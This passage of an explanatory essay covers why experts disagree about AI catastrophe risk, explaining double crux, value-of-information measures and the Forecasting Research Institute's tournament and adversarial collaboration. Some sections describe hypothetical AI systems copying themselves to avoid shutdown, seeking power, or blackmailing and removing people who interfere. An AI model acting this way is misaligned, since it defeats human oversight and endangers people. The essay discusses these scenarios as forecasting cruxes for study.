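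Ordinary researchers' estimates are also far apart, so the argument doesn't depend on three famous men. If structural engineers disagreed that much about whether a bridge would collapse, most people would avoid it. Some of the division may be hidden, because researchers who have never studied the case for catastrophe might disagree more if they did. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves agreed in the joint article that nobody has solved alignment and that evaluations often fail to detect misaligned behaviour.

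Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker comparison when they write that roughly 100 out of 100 scientists on the Manhattan Project would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of global catastrophe. Those scientists would have been agreeing about how bad such a war would be, which is easier than agreeing about how likely it is. Most AI experts would presumably agree that a hostile superintelligence would be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether anyone will build one and whether people could control it. Those questions involve politics and business as well as how the technology works.

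Three laureates are also too few to show how a field divides. Even if they had been a random sample, finding two of the three worried would be consistent with anywhere from about 9% to 99% of the field being worried. An immature field also may not have two camps, because its members might all be deeply unsure, as the LEAP panellists largely were about AI progress. In that case, the best-known scientists would look more divided than the rest mainly because they sound more certain.

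### When outliers are right

Unrepresentative people can still be right, and the typical expert has underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2025 the median LEAP panellist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the panel gave less than 30%. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*). If the median panellist thought the breakthrough equally likely in every year, their forecast implied only about a 7% chance of it happening so soon.

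A shorter-range forecast was not much more accurate. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The people with the most aggressive forecasts were surprised too. Forecasters can be closer to the truth than the median expert and still judge timing poorly. Lifland and colleagues based their new dates largely on an estimate that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They had also moved their dates two to four years later during 2025, but have since reversed that change.

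Someone could also be right about the pace of progress but wrong about the risk of catastrophe. Even assuming rapid progress, the LEAP panel gave a median estimate of 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. If the typical expert's only mistake is underestimating the speed of progress, correcting it would still leave their estimate far below Hinton's.

A change of mind may be better evidence than a long-held position, because someone who has always expected disaster would probably say so whether or not the danger was growing. Christiano used to think that AI would take off gradually and that people could make it safe, but he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His shift therefore deserves some weight, but less than it would if newspapers were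 equally keen to report on researchers who had become less worried.

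## How can the question that divides two people be found?

Two people can argue about AI risk for hours without discussing anything that would change either one's mind. One might show that chatbots still make elementary mistakes, for example, when the other already agrees that they do. To make progress, they need to find a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches people to look for cruxes in conversation. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks people for probabilities and calculates how much each possible crux matters to them.

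### Double crux

A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about, where either would change their mind about the original dispute if they changed their mind about the claim. In CFAR's example, one person supports school uniforms because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. The other opposes uniforms and doubts that they have this effect. If each would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about the effect, they have found a double crux.

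Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, divides the method into five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a matter of degree, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining terms and choosing a test case. "Should this company release this model next month?" is easier to discuss than "Is this company reckless?"
3. Look for cruxes. Each person lists what would change their own mind, and the two compare lists to find a claim that appears on both.
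4. Check the claim. Each person imagines learning that they were wrong about it and asks whether their view would really change.
5. Repeat the process with the new claim, until they reach something they can look up or test.

Sabien says the two people have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they haven't settled the claim. For example, they might agree that AI development should slow down if advanced AI will resist being switched off, and needn't otherwise. They would still disagree about AI, but they would know what evidence to look for.

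People in an ordinary argument have to guess at each other's reasons, and they have an incentive to hide their own weak points. Double crux avoids this guesswork because each person knows their own beliefs best and tells the other which ones to challenge.

### Does the method work?

Sabien acknowledges that double crux "has yet to receive formal study". The evidence comes mostly from CFAR's own workshops, where pairs of participants had about 20 minutes to try the method. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of the conversation at 8.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.6 among the rest. The difference is small, so much of the benefit may come from talking to a cooperative partner. The participants had also chosen to attend the workshop, and nobody checked whether their beliefs became more accurate.

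At one workshop, CFAR's instructors taught double crux to half the participants and general principles of good discussion to the other half. The instructors thought the double crux group was noticeably better at resolving disagreements. But only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, which alone may explain the difference.

*Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* proposes a better experiment. Pairs of people who disagree about a factual question would receive no advice, general advice on good conversation, or training in double crux, and then talk for at least 30 minutes. They would give probabilities before and after talking, and earn money for accuracy. The experiment would measure whether they moved towards the right answer as well as towards each other, since two people can agree on something false. No results appear to have been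 published.

### Beliefs that rest on many small reasons

Double crux works badly when a belief rests on many small reasons. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 100 on an AI catastrophe and then hears ten independent arguments, each of which doubles the odds. Their estimate rises to about 91%. If a friend refutes any one of the arguments, the estimate falls only to about 84%. None of the ten is a crux, even though together they account for almost all of the person's worry. CFAR advises people who have "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient" to say so and continue however seems best. This is sensible, but it leaves open which question they should discuss.

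People may also call something a crux when it is only a strong reason. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI development should slow down, and says their crux is that advanced AI will resist being switched off, which they think is 60% likely. If they would abandon their view without that claim, they can't be more than 60% sure of the view. Since they are 90% sure, other reasons must be supporting it.

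Supporters of double crux reply that many reasons often depend on a single assumption. Someone might have ten reasons to think people would lose control of a superintelligent AI, but those reasons would matter this century only if someone could build one before 2100. Two people arguing about the ten reasons could easily overlook that assumption.

Even so, two people may have different cruxes. If each person had a crux in a third of disputes, independently of the other, both would have one in only a ninth of them, and even then the two cruxes might not match. CFAR's participants reported more success than that, but they chose what to disagree about.

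*Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* notes that the method can also fail when people disagree about how to judge what is true. If one person trusts a careful theoretical argument and the other trusts only demonstrations, they will have the same dispute over each new claim. Sometimes neither person knows enough. A reader's comment under Sabien's chapter compares this to people with no medical training debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly, when they should be reading a textbook.

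### Measuring a crux with forecasts

Forecasts can measure how much a question matters even if no single answer would reverse anyone's view. Each person estimates the probability that the answer will be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it is yes and if it is no. Suppose A is worried about AI, B is not, and the question dividing them is whether, by 2030, independent testers will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

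| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux happens | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 38% | 5.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 8% | 0.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% |

A person's current estimate should equal the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. A's answers are consistent because 0.4 × 38% + 0.6 × 8% = 20%, and B's because 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%.

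Value of information (VOI) is how much learning the answer would change one person's belief on average. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If someone's estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the divergence is:

*D* = *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

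The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(crux) × *D* if it happens + P(no crux) × *D* if it doesn't

For A, this is 0.4 × 0.0859 + 0.6 × 0.0553 = 0.0675. For B, it is 0.0064, mainly because an estimate of 1% leaves less uncertainty to remove. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also divide the result by the most a person could learn, which is the amount they would learn if they found out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That maximum is −*p* × ln(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *p*), or 0.500 for A and 0.056 for B. The crux provides 13.5% of the maximum for A and 11.4% for B, so it is about equally informative to both.

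Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer would change the gap between two people on average. The figures that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give for their best crux correspond to this formula:

VOD = gap now − (P(crux) × gap if it happens + P(no crux) × gap if it doesn't)

A convergent crux is a question whose answer should, on average, bring two people's views closer together, and a divergent crux is one whose answer should push them further apart.

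A and B are now 19 percentage points apart. If the crux happens, both become more worried, but A's estimate rises much more, so the gap grows to 32.5 points. If it doesn't happen, the gap shrinks to 7.5 points. The expected gap depends on whose probability for the crux we use. It is 17.5 points with A's 40% and 10 points with B's 10%. With 25%, halfway between the two, it is 13.75 points, so the value of discrimination is 19 − 13.75 = 5.25 points. The crux is therefore convergent, even though the gap would grow if it happened.

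The result also depends on the scale used to measure the disagreement. Measured as a ratio, the disagreement shrinks whether or not the crux happens. A's estimate is now 20 times B's. It would be about 7 times B's if the crux happened and 16 times B's if it didn't.

A and B can expect to move closer in percentage points only because they disagree about how likely the crux is. Suppose B, like A, gave it a 40% chance, with a 1.75% risk of catastrophe if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. B's current estimate would still be 1%, but the gap between A and B would be 36.25 points if the crux happened and 7.5 if it didn't. The average, weighted by those chances, is 19 points, the same as the current gap. When two people give a crux the same probability, they can never expect the answer to reduce the gap between their estimates.

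Agreement about the near future is a serious obstacle to resolving the dispute over AI risk, because people who expect the same events have no reason to predict that those events will narrow their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues note that AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament often agreed about short-term developments while disagreeing about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later adversarial collaboration, the best crux would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptical one. Events in the next few years could still change many people's minds.

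### Asking experts for warning signs

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than those on public forecasting sites. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They found the experts through recommendations. Thirteen of the experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

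Interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Each then built a conditional tree, a diagram of events that would change that estimate. Interviewers usually asked for a warning sign that might appear by 2030, then a stronger one by 2050 and another by 2070, though interviewees could choose other years. For each event, the interviewee suggested several possibilities, picked one and re-estimated the risk if it happened. The events had to seem at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to one of the most valuable questions.

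A team of writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers to help shorten the list. The eight later spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

The interviews appeared to work very well. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison were more informative to the superforecasters than any of the ten popular questions. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among questions due later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

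However, the comparison favoured the interviews. The researchers chose many of the interview questions partly because the same superforecasters had already found them informative, but chose the popular questions mainly for the number of people who had answered them. The ninefold difference therefore reflects the effects of both the interviews and the way the questions were selected.

Single respondents also had a large effect on the scores. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would prevent many people from voting, travelling, using their money or doing other ordinary things. It averaged 3.6% of the maximum value of information across eight respondents, but one superforecaster's answers scored 25%. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven respondents averaged about 0.5%, much closer to the 0.28%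 scored by the best popular question.

McCaslin and colleagues also asked 11 worried experts to rate some of the questions. The table shows the average share of the maximum value of information.

| Possible event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
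| AI prevents many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system by 2050 because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and practical to make | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high in 2070 but safety is poor | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
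| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 (a popular question) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The questions that superforecasters found most informative were mostly about visible harm, while the experts learned most from questions about whether people can make AI safe. A worried expert who wants to persuade a superforecaster might therefore spend hours on a question that matters far less to the superforecaster. The experts also found the popular question about human-level intelligence more informative than several of the interview questions, so the ninefold advantage may not apply to experts. Only four to six experts rated each question, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

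The study also tested, on a small scale, whether people know what would change someone else's mind. Before the experts rated the questions, five of the researchers' colleagues who had worked closely with worried experts tried to pick the ones those experts would find most informative. They did badly, and for the 2030 questions their ratings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' own. The experts ranked a question about AI systems buying goods and services by themselves second among the 2030 questions, while the colleagues and the superforecasters had both ranked it in the bottom half.

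### Answers that don't add up or come too late

Conditional forecasts are difficult, and people often give answers that can't all be true. If A kept the 20% estimate and the 40% chance for the crux but put the risk at 60% if the crux happened, the overall risk would have to be at least 24%, which is more than A's estimate. McCaslin and colleagues' survey software detected answers like these and asked people to revise them.

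The check misses some mistakes because the survey didn't ask for the risk if the crux doesn't happen. The researchers calculate it from the other three numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the data from its adversarial collaboration, records the same three numbers for each person and question. B's 1%, 10% and 5.5% give a risk of 0.5% if the crux doesn't happen. But if asked directly, B might think nothing had changed and still say 1%. B's two conditional forecasts would then have a weighted average of 1.45%, which contradicts the original 1%, and the check would miss the contradiction.

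Current estimates can also change while researchers are measuring cruxes. After the main survey in July 2023, seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk in 16 combinations of events. By then, two of them had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have caused the change. For 13 of the 15 questions in the main ratings, the event happening would have changed the superforecasters' estimates by less than this factor on average.

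The most informative questions may take decades to answer. The two that the worried experts rated highest can't be settled until 2070, which may be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Questions that can be settled sooner are more useful for decisions but usually reveal less about the final outcome. People also may not change their minds in the way they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions are settled in 2030.

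### Disputes about words

Some disagreements have no crux because the two people are only using a word differently. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two people stop using the disputed word and try to restate their disagreement without it. If they can't find any part of the original dispute that they still disagree about, the dispute was verbal.

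Alice and Bob, whose estimates of "doom" differed only because they defined it differently, would discover this if they restated their estimates without the word. They might still disagree about whether losing power is acceptable, which no forecast will settle. Chalmers also thinks the test may eventually stop working, because some words, possibly including "ought", may be too basic to replace. Two people who disagree about whether humanity ought to risk losing power may have no simpler way to state their disagreement.

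Vague words can hide disagreements too. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA official in the 1950s whose analysts had all agreed to call something a "serious possibility". When Kent asked what probability they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Precise definitions don't always solve the problem. McCaslin and colleagues' question about aligned AGI had detailed criteria for both "aligned" and "AGI", but "no aligned AGI by 2070" could mean either that every AGI is dangerous or that nobody has built one. On average, the experts said this outcome would make them about 1.5 times as worried, while the superforecasters said it would make them slightly less worried. The superforecasters may have been imagining a world without AGI. Asking separately whether AGI will exist and, if it does, whether it will be aligned would show whether the two groups draw opposite conclusions from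 the same event.

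## Does working together bring worried and unworried forecasters closer?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought worried and unworried forecasters together and recorded their estimates as they argued. The first time was a large tournament about many global dangers, and the second was a small project about AI alone. Neither closed much of the gap between the two groups, but the second showed in some detail what the gap consists of.

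### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate policy rarely say how likely they think a catastrophe is. The organisers therefore wanted to record both groups' beliefs, even though "they might both be wrong".

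Participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. An AI expert who thought the superforecasters were dangerously complacent therefore had a reason to explain why as clearly as possible.

These incentives made little difference. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, about six times the median superforecaster's 2.13%. For extinction, the experts' median was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

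The two groups' forecasts were closer for events expected sooner. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils, in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it in 2035.

Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will soon check their forecasts. In support of this, they found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also thought other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk were higher than they were.

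The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only once it is very capable would make such forecasts. Participants' mistaken guesses about one another's views are more revealing. The most worried participants underestimated how far others' views were from their own, which is the opposite of false polarization. Careless guessing could explain part of the error, because most estimates were near zero.

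### Eight weeks with an opponent

Some critics blamed the tournament itself. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Rosenberg and colleagues designed an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 partly to test whether better experts and more discussion would produce agreement.

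Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and argued their case well. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved these researchers.

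The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The sceptics therefore studied the case for concern much more thoroughly than the concerned group studied the case against it.

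Every forecaster estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, at the start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
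| Sceptics, at the start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but little of that came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the way governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three cut their estimate from 60% to 30%. Only one clearly cited a point about the underlying question, a better understanding of how often other species have died out since humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The median of 11 people is a single person's answer, so a small change in it means little.

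Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, that many things would have to go wrong first, and that the evidence was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem and that competition would make developers careless.

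This was a fairly easy test, since participants had spent two months hearing these arguments and Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves. A harder test would mix real sceptics' arguments with concerned participants' imitations and check whether sceptics could tell them apart. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them, but seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with their opponents.

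Scholars who work with their opponents on other subjects also often fail to change each other's minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Scholars in these projects can usually run a new study to test their dispute. The forecasters couldn't run an experiment to test predictions about 2100, so they mostly had to respond to one another's opinions.

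### Which events would narrow the gap?

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four that the organisers defined more carefully. The table gives the groups' median forecasts for some events that could happen by 2030. The last column shows how much the disagreement between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic should change, on average, when they learn whether the event happened.

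| Possible event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 1% | 5.4% smaller |
| AI can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% smaller |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% smaller |
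| A developer disables a costly AI system because it sought power | 30% | 5% | 2.0% smaller |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% smaller |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2.0% larger |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% larger |

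The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can survive and spread by itself. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants under the aliases Yael, who was concerned, and Blake, who was sceptical. Yael's estimate of the risk was 22.9% and Blake's was 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Both thought testers were more likely not to find these abilities, and the expected gap across the two outcomes is about 21.5 points.

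This crux narrows the gap mainly because concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years passed without such a discovery. The discovery would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but sceptics gave it only a 1% chance of happening. This was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, but many pairs would end up no closer, and a few would move further apart. Some concerned participants thought the discovery would be good news, because it would show that testers could catch dangerous abilities in time.

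Each group would learn most from finding out whether people on its own side had changed their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster in the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the alignment researchers' views said that such a change would not affect their own views. Rosenberg and colleagues think people expected to follow their peers because, if someone they trust changed their mind, that would suggest important new evidence had appeared. Sceptics didn't trust alignment researchers enough to draw that conclusion.

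Popular topics were often useless as cruxes. The median person in each group expected their risk estimate to stay the same whether or not the American economy grew by at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether or not the US government required companies to test AI systems before deployment.

The percentages in the table are rough. Rosenberg and colleagues picked out the best crux after seeing 22 people's answers to dozens of questions, and the highest score in such a small sample is probably partly due to luck. Answers also changed when people spent longer on them. Participants estimated how the risk of existential catastrophe would change if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said the risk would rise to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's original estimate.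 Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

Even the best crux is open to interpretation. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what "avoiding being deactivated" meant. It could mean that an AI rents servers from several companies and starts a new copy whenever someone shuts one down, or that it breaks into secure computing centres, which is much harder. Worried people may picture the second, more alarming version while sceptics picture the trivial first one, and so predict different reactions to the same words.

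### What the two sides disagreed about

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

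The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. The last few tasks might be the hardest to automate, as they have been with driverless cars. Machines that think well might still be clumsy in the physical world. People might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could pay, persuade or blackmail people, and that human-level systems would quickly help to build better ones.

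The two groups differed most on whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100. The median concerned participant gave this a 12% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 0.02%, which is 600 times lower. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. Concerned participants argued that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from taking resources and removing people who might interfere. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no reason to think it likely. They said that an AI could be indifferent to people and leave them alone, and that violence and deception have drawbacks for whoever uses them.

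These disputes rested on a disagreement about how to reason. Sceptics relied on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. They noted that big changes usually take a long time, that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and that many frightening predictions about technology have come to nothing. The concerned group thought ordinary base rates were a poor guide to something so new, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. When they did use history, they pointed to the many large mammals that died out after a more intelligent species arrived.

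One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, noticed that the two groups set up the calculation in opposite ways. Sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. This can produce a large gap between their estimates even if they agree on the probability of each step. Suppose there are four independent steps, such as solving alignment and getting governments to cooperate, and each has a 30% chance of failing. If extinction requires all four to fail, its probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If a single failure is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

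The underlying disagreement, then, is whether one safeguard would be enough or humanity needs all of them. This is more specific than whether to trust theory or base rates, and engineers answer similar questions about aircraft and power stations. But engineers can test the parts of an aircraft separately, and the two groups have not agreed on how to divide the arrival of superintelligent AI into parts.

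### Agreement over a thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The new list included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table shows the median chance that at least one of these would happen.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
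| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. The two groups saw similar danger overall, but the concerned group expected almost all of it this century, while the sceptics expected most of it later.

The agreement comes partly from widening the list of harms and partly from extending the period. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider list of harms, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and only a third higher over 1,000 years. In percentage points, however, widening the list increased the gap from about 20 to 27, and extending the period then reduced it to 10.

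The groups may also have been worried about different things. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group that human misuse of AI would make life miserable by 2100 (medians of 4% and 2%), but a far lower chance of extinction. Two people can both give a 35% chance to a list of disasters while one is thinking of a lasting dictatorship and the other of human extinction.

The groups' answers also did not fully overlap. At least three quarters of the concerned participants gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding all these harms than the median sceptic did. People who have no idea what will happen in the next thousand years may also give middling answers, which would make any two groups look alike.

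The sceptics still did not seem to think AI was safe. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Some people who agreed with the concerned group were also uncomfortable with the focus on extinction. One reader of the institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome, but otherwise had estimates like the concerned group's.

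### A shared near future or separate worldviews?

In the collaboration, the concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about the next few years, whereas the tournament fits fairly well with the idea that the two sides differ only about what happens later. The collaboration's groups did give similar forecasts for 2030 about AI's ability to write software (65% in the concerned group and 70% among the sceptics) and whether AI would become a much higher priority for one American party than the other (20% in both). But they differed sharply about how AI would behave and how governments would respond. The concerned group gave a 65% chance that at least four studies would show AI models pursuing goals such as gaining resources, compared with the sceptics' 14%. The groups' median forecasts for a US law requiring tests before deployment were 80% and 10%.

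The participants were looking for questions that divided them, so this list probably exaggerates how much they disagreed about the near future. These disagreements can't explain much of the gap between their risk estimates. If both sides knew that testers had found an AI that could spread and avoid being shut down, the worried group's median estimate would be 25% and the unworried group's would be 1%.

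The other interpretation is that the two sides hold different worldviews, and that no event in the near future will settle their disagreement. The evidence that their worldviews differ is good. An agreed theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged. Gus, one of the sceptics, said of the alignment researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me".

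New evidence might still settle the matter. Small expected changes are partly a matter of arithmetic, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, however open-minded they are. The sceptics' answers about how they would respond to a real shock are more informative. Their median estimate would rise to 1% if testers found the dangerous abilities and to 1.3% if AI caused two deadly events of increasing size. Two separate tenfold increases in the odds would take someone from 0.1% to about 9%, well within the range of the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react to several such events together, so the study can't rule out that a run of bad news would bring the two sides close.

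Good news would probably have less effect. If no tester found the dangerous abilities by 2030, the concerned participants' median estimate would fall only from 25% to about 23%. But people may change their minds more than they expect. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three lowered theirs during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

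Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed and excluded anyone in the middle, so the study doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The organisers decided how large the two groups were and how far apart their views would be. The study is better evidence about why committed, well-informed opponents disagree, though it had only 11 people on each side. The concerned participants also differed widely among themselves, with final estimates from 2.4% to 55%.

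### What has happened since

If one side had forecast recent events much better, that might be a reason to trust its view of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

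| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the olympiad result nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, the result favours the experts' view of AI progress by nearly four to one. The other three results favour it too, but all four reflect the same surprise about language models, so their ratios shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent. The results are also evidence about how fast AI is progressing, and someone could foresee that AI would solve olympiad problems by 2025 and still be wrong about whether it will kill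 anyone.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. One reason is that specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where progress was slow. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

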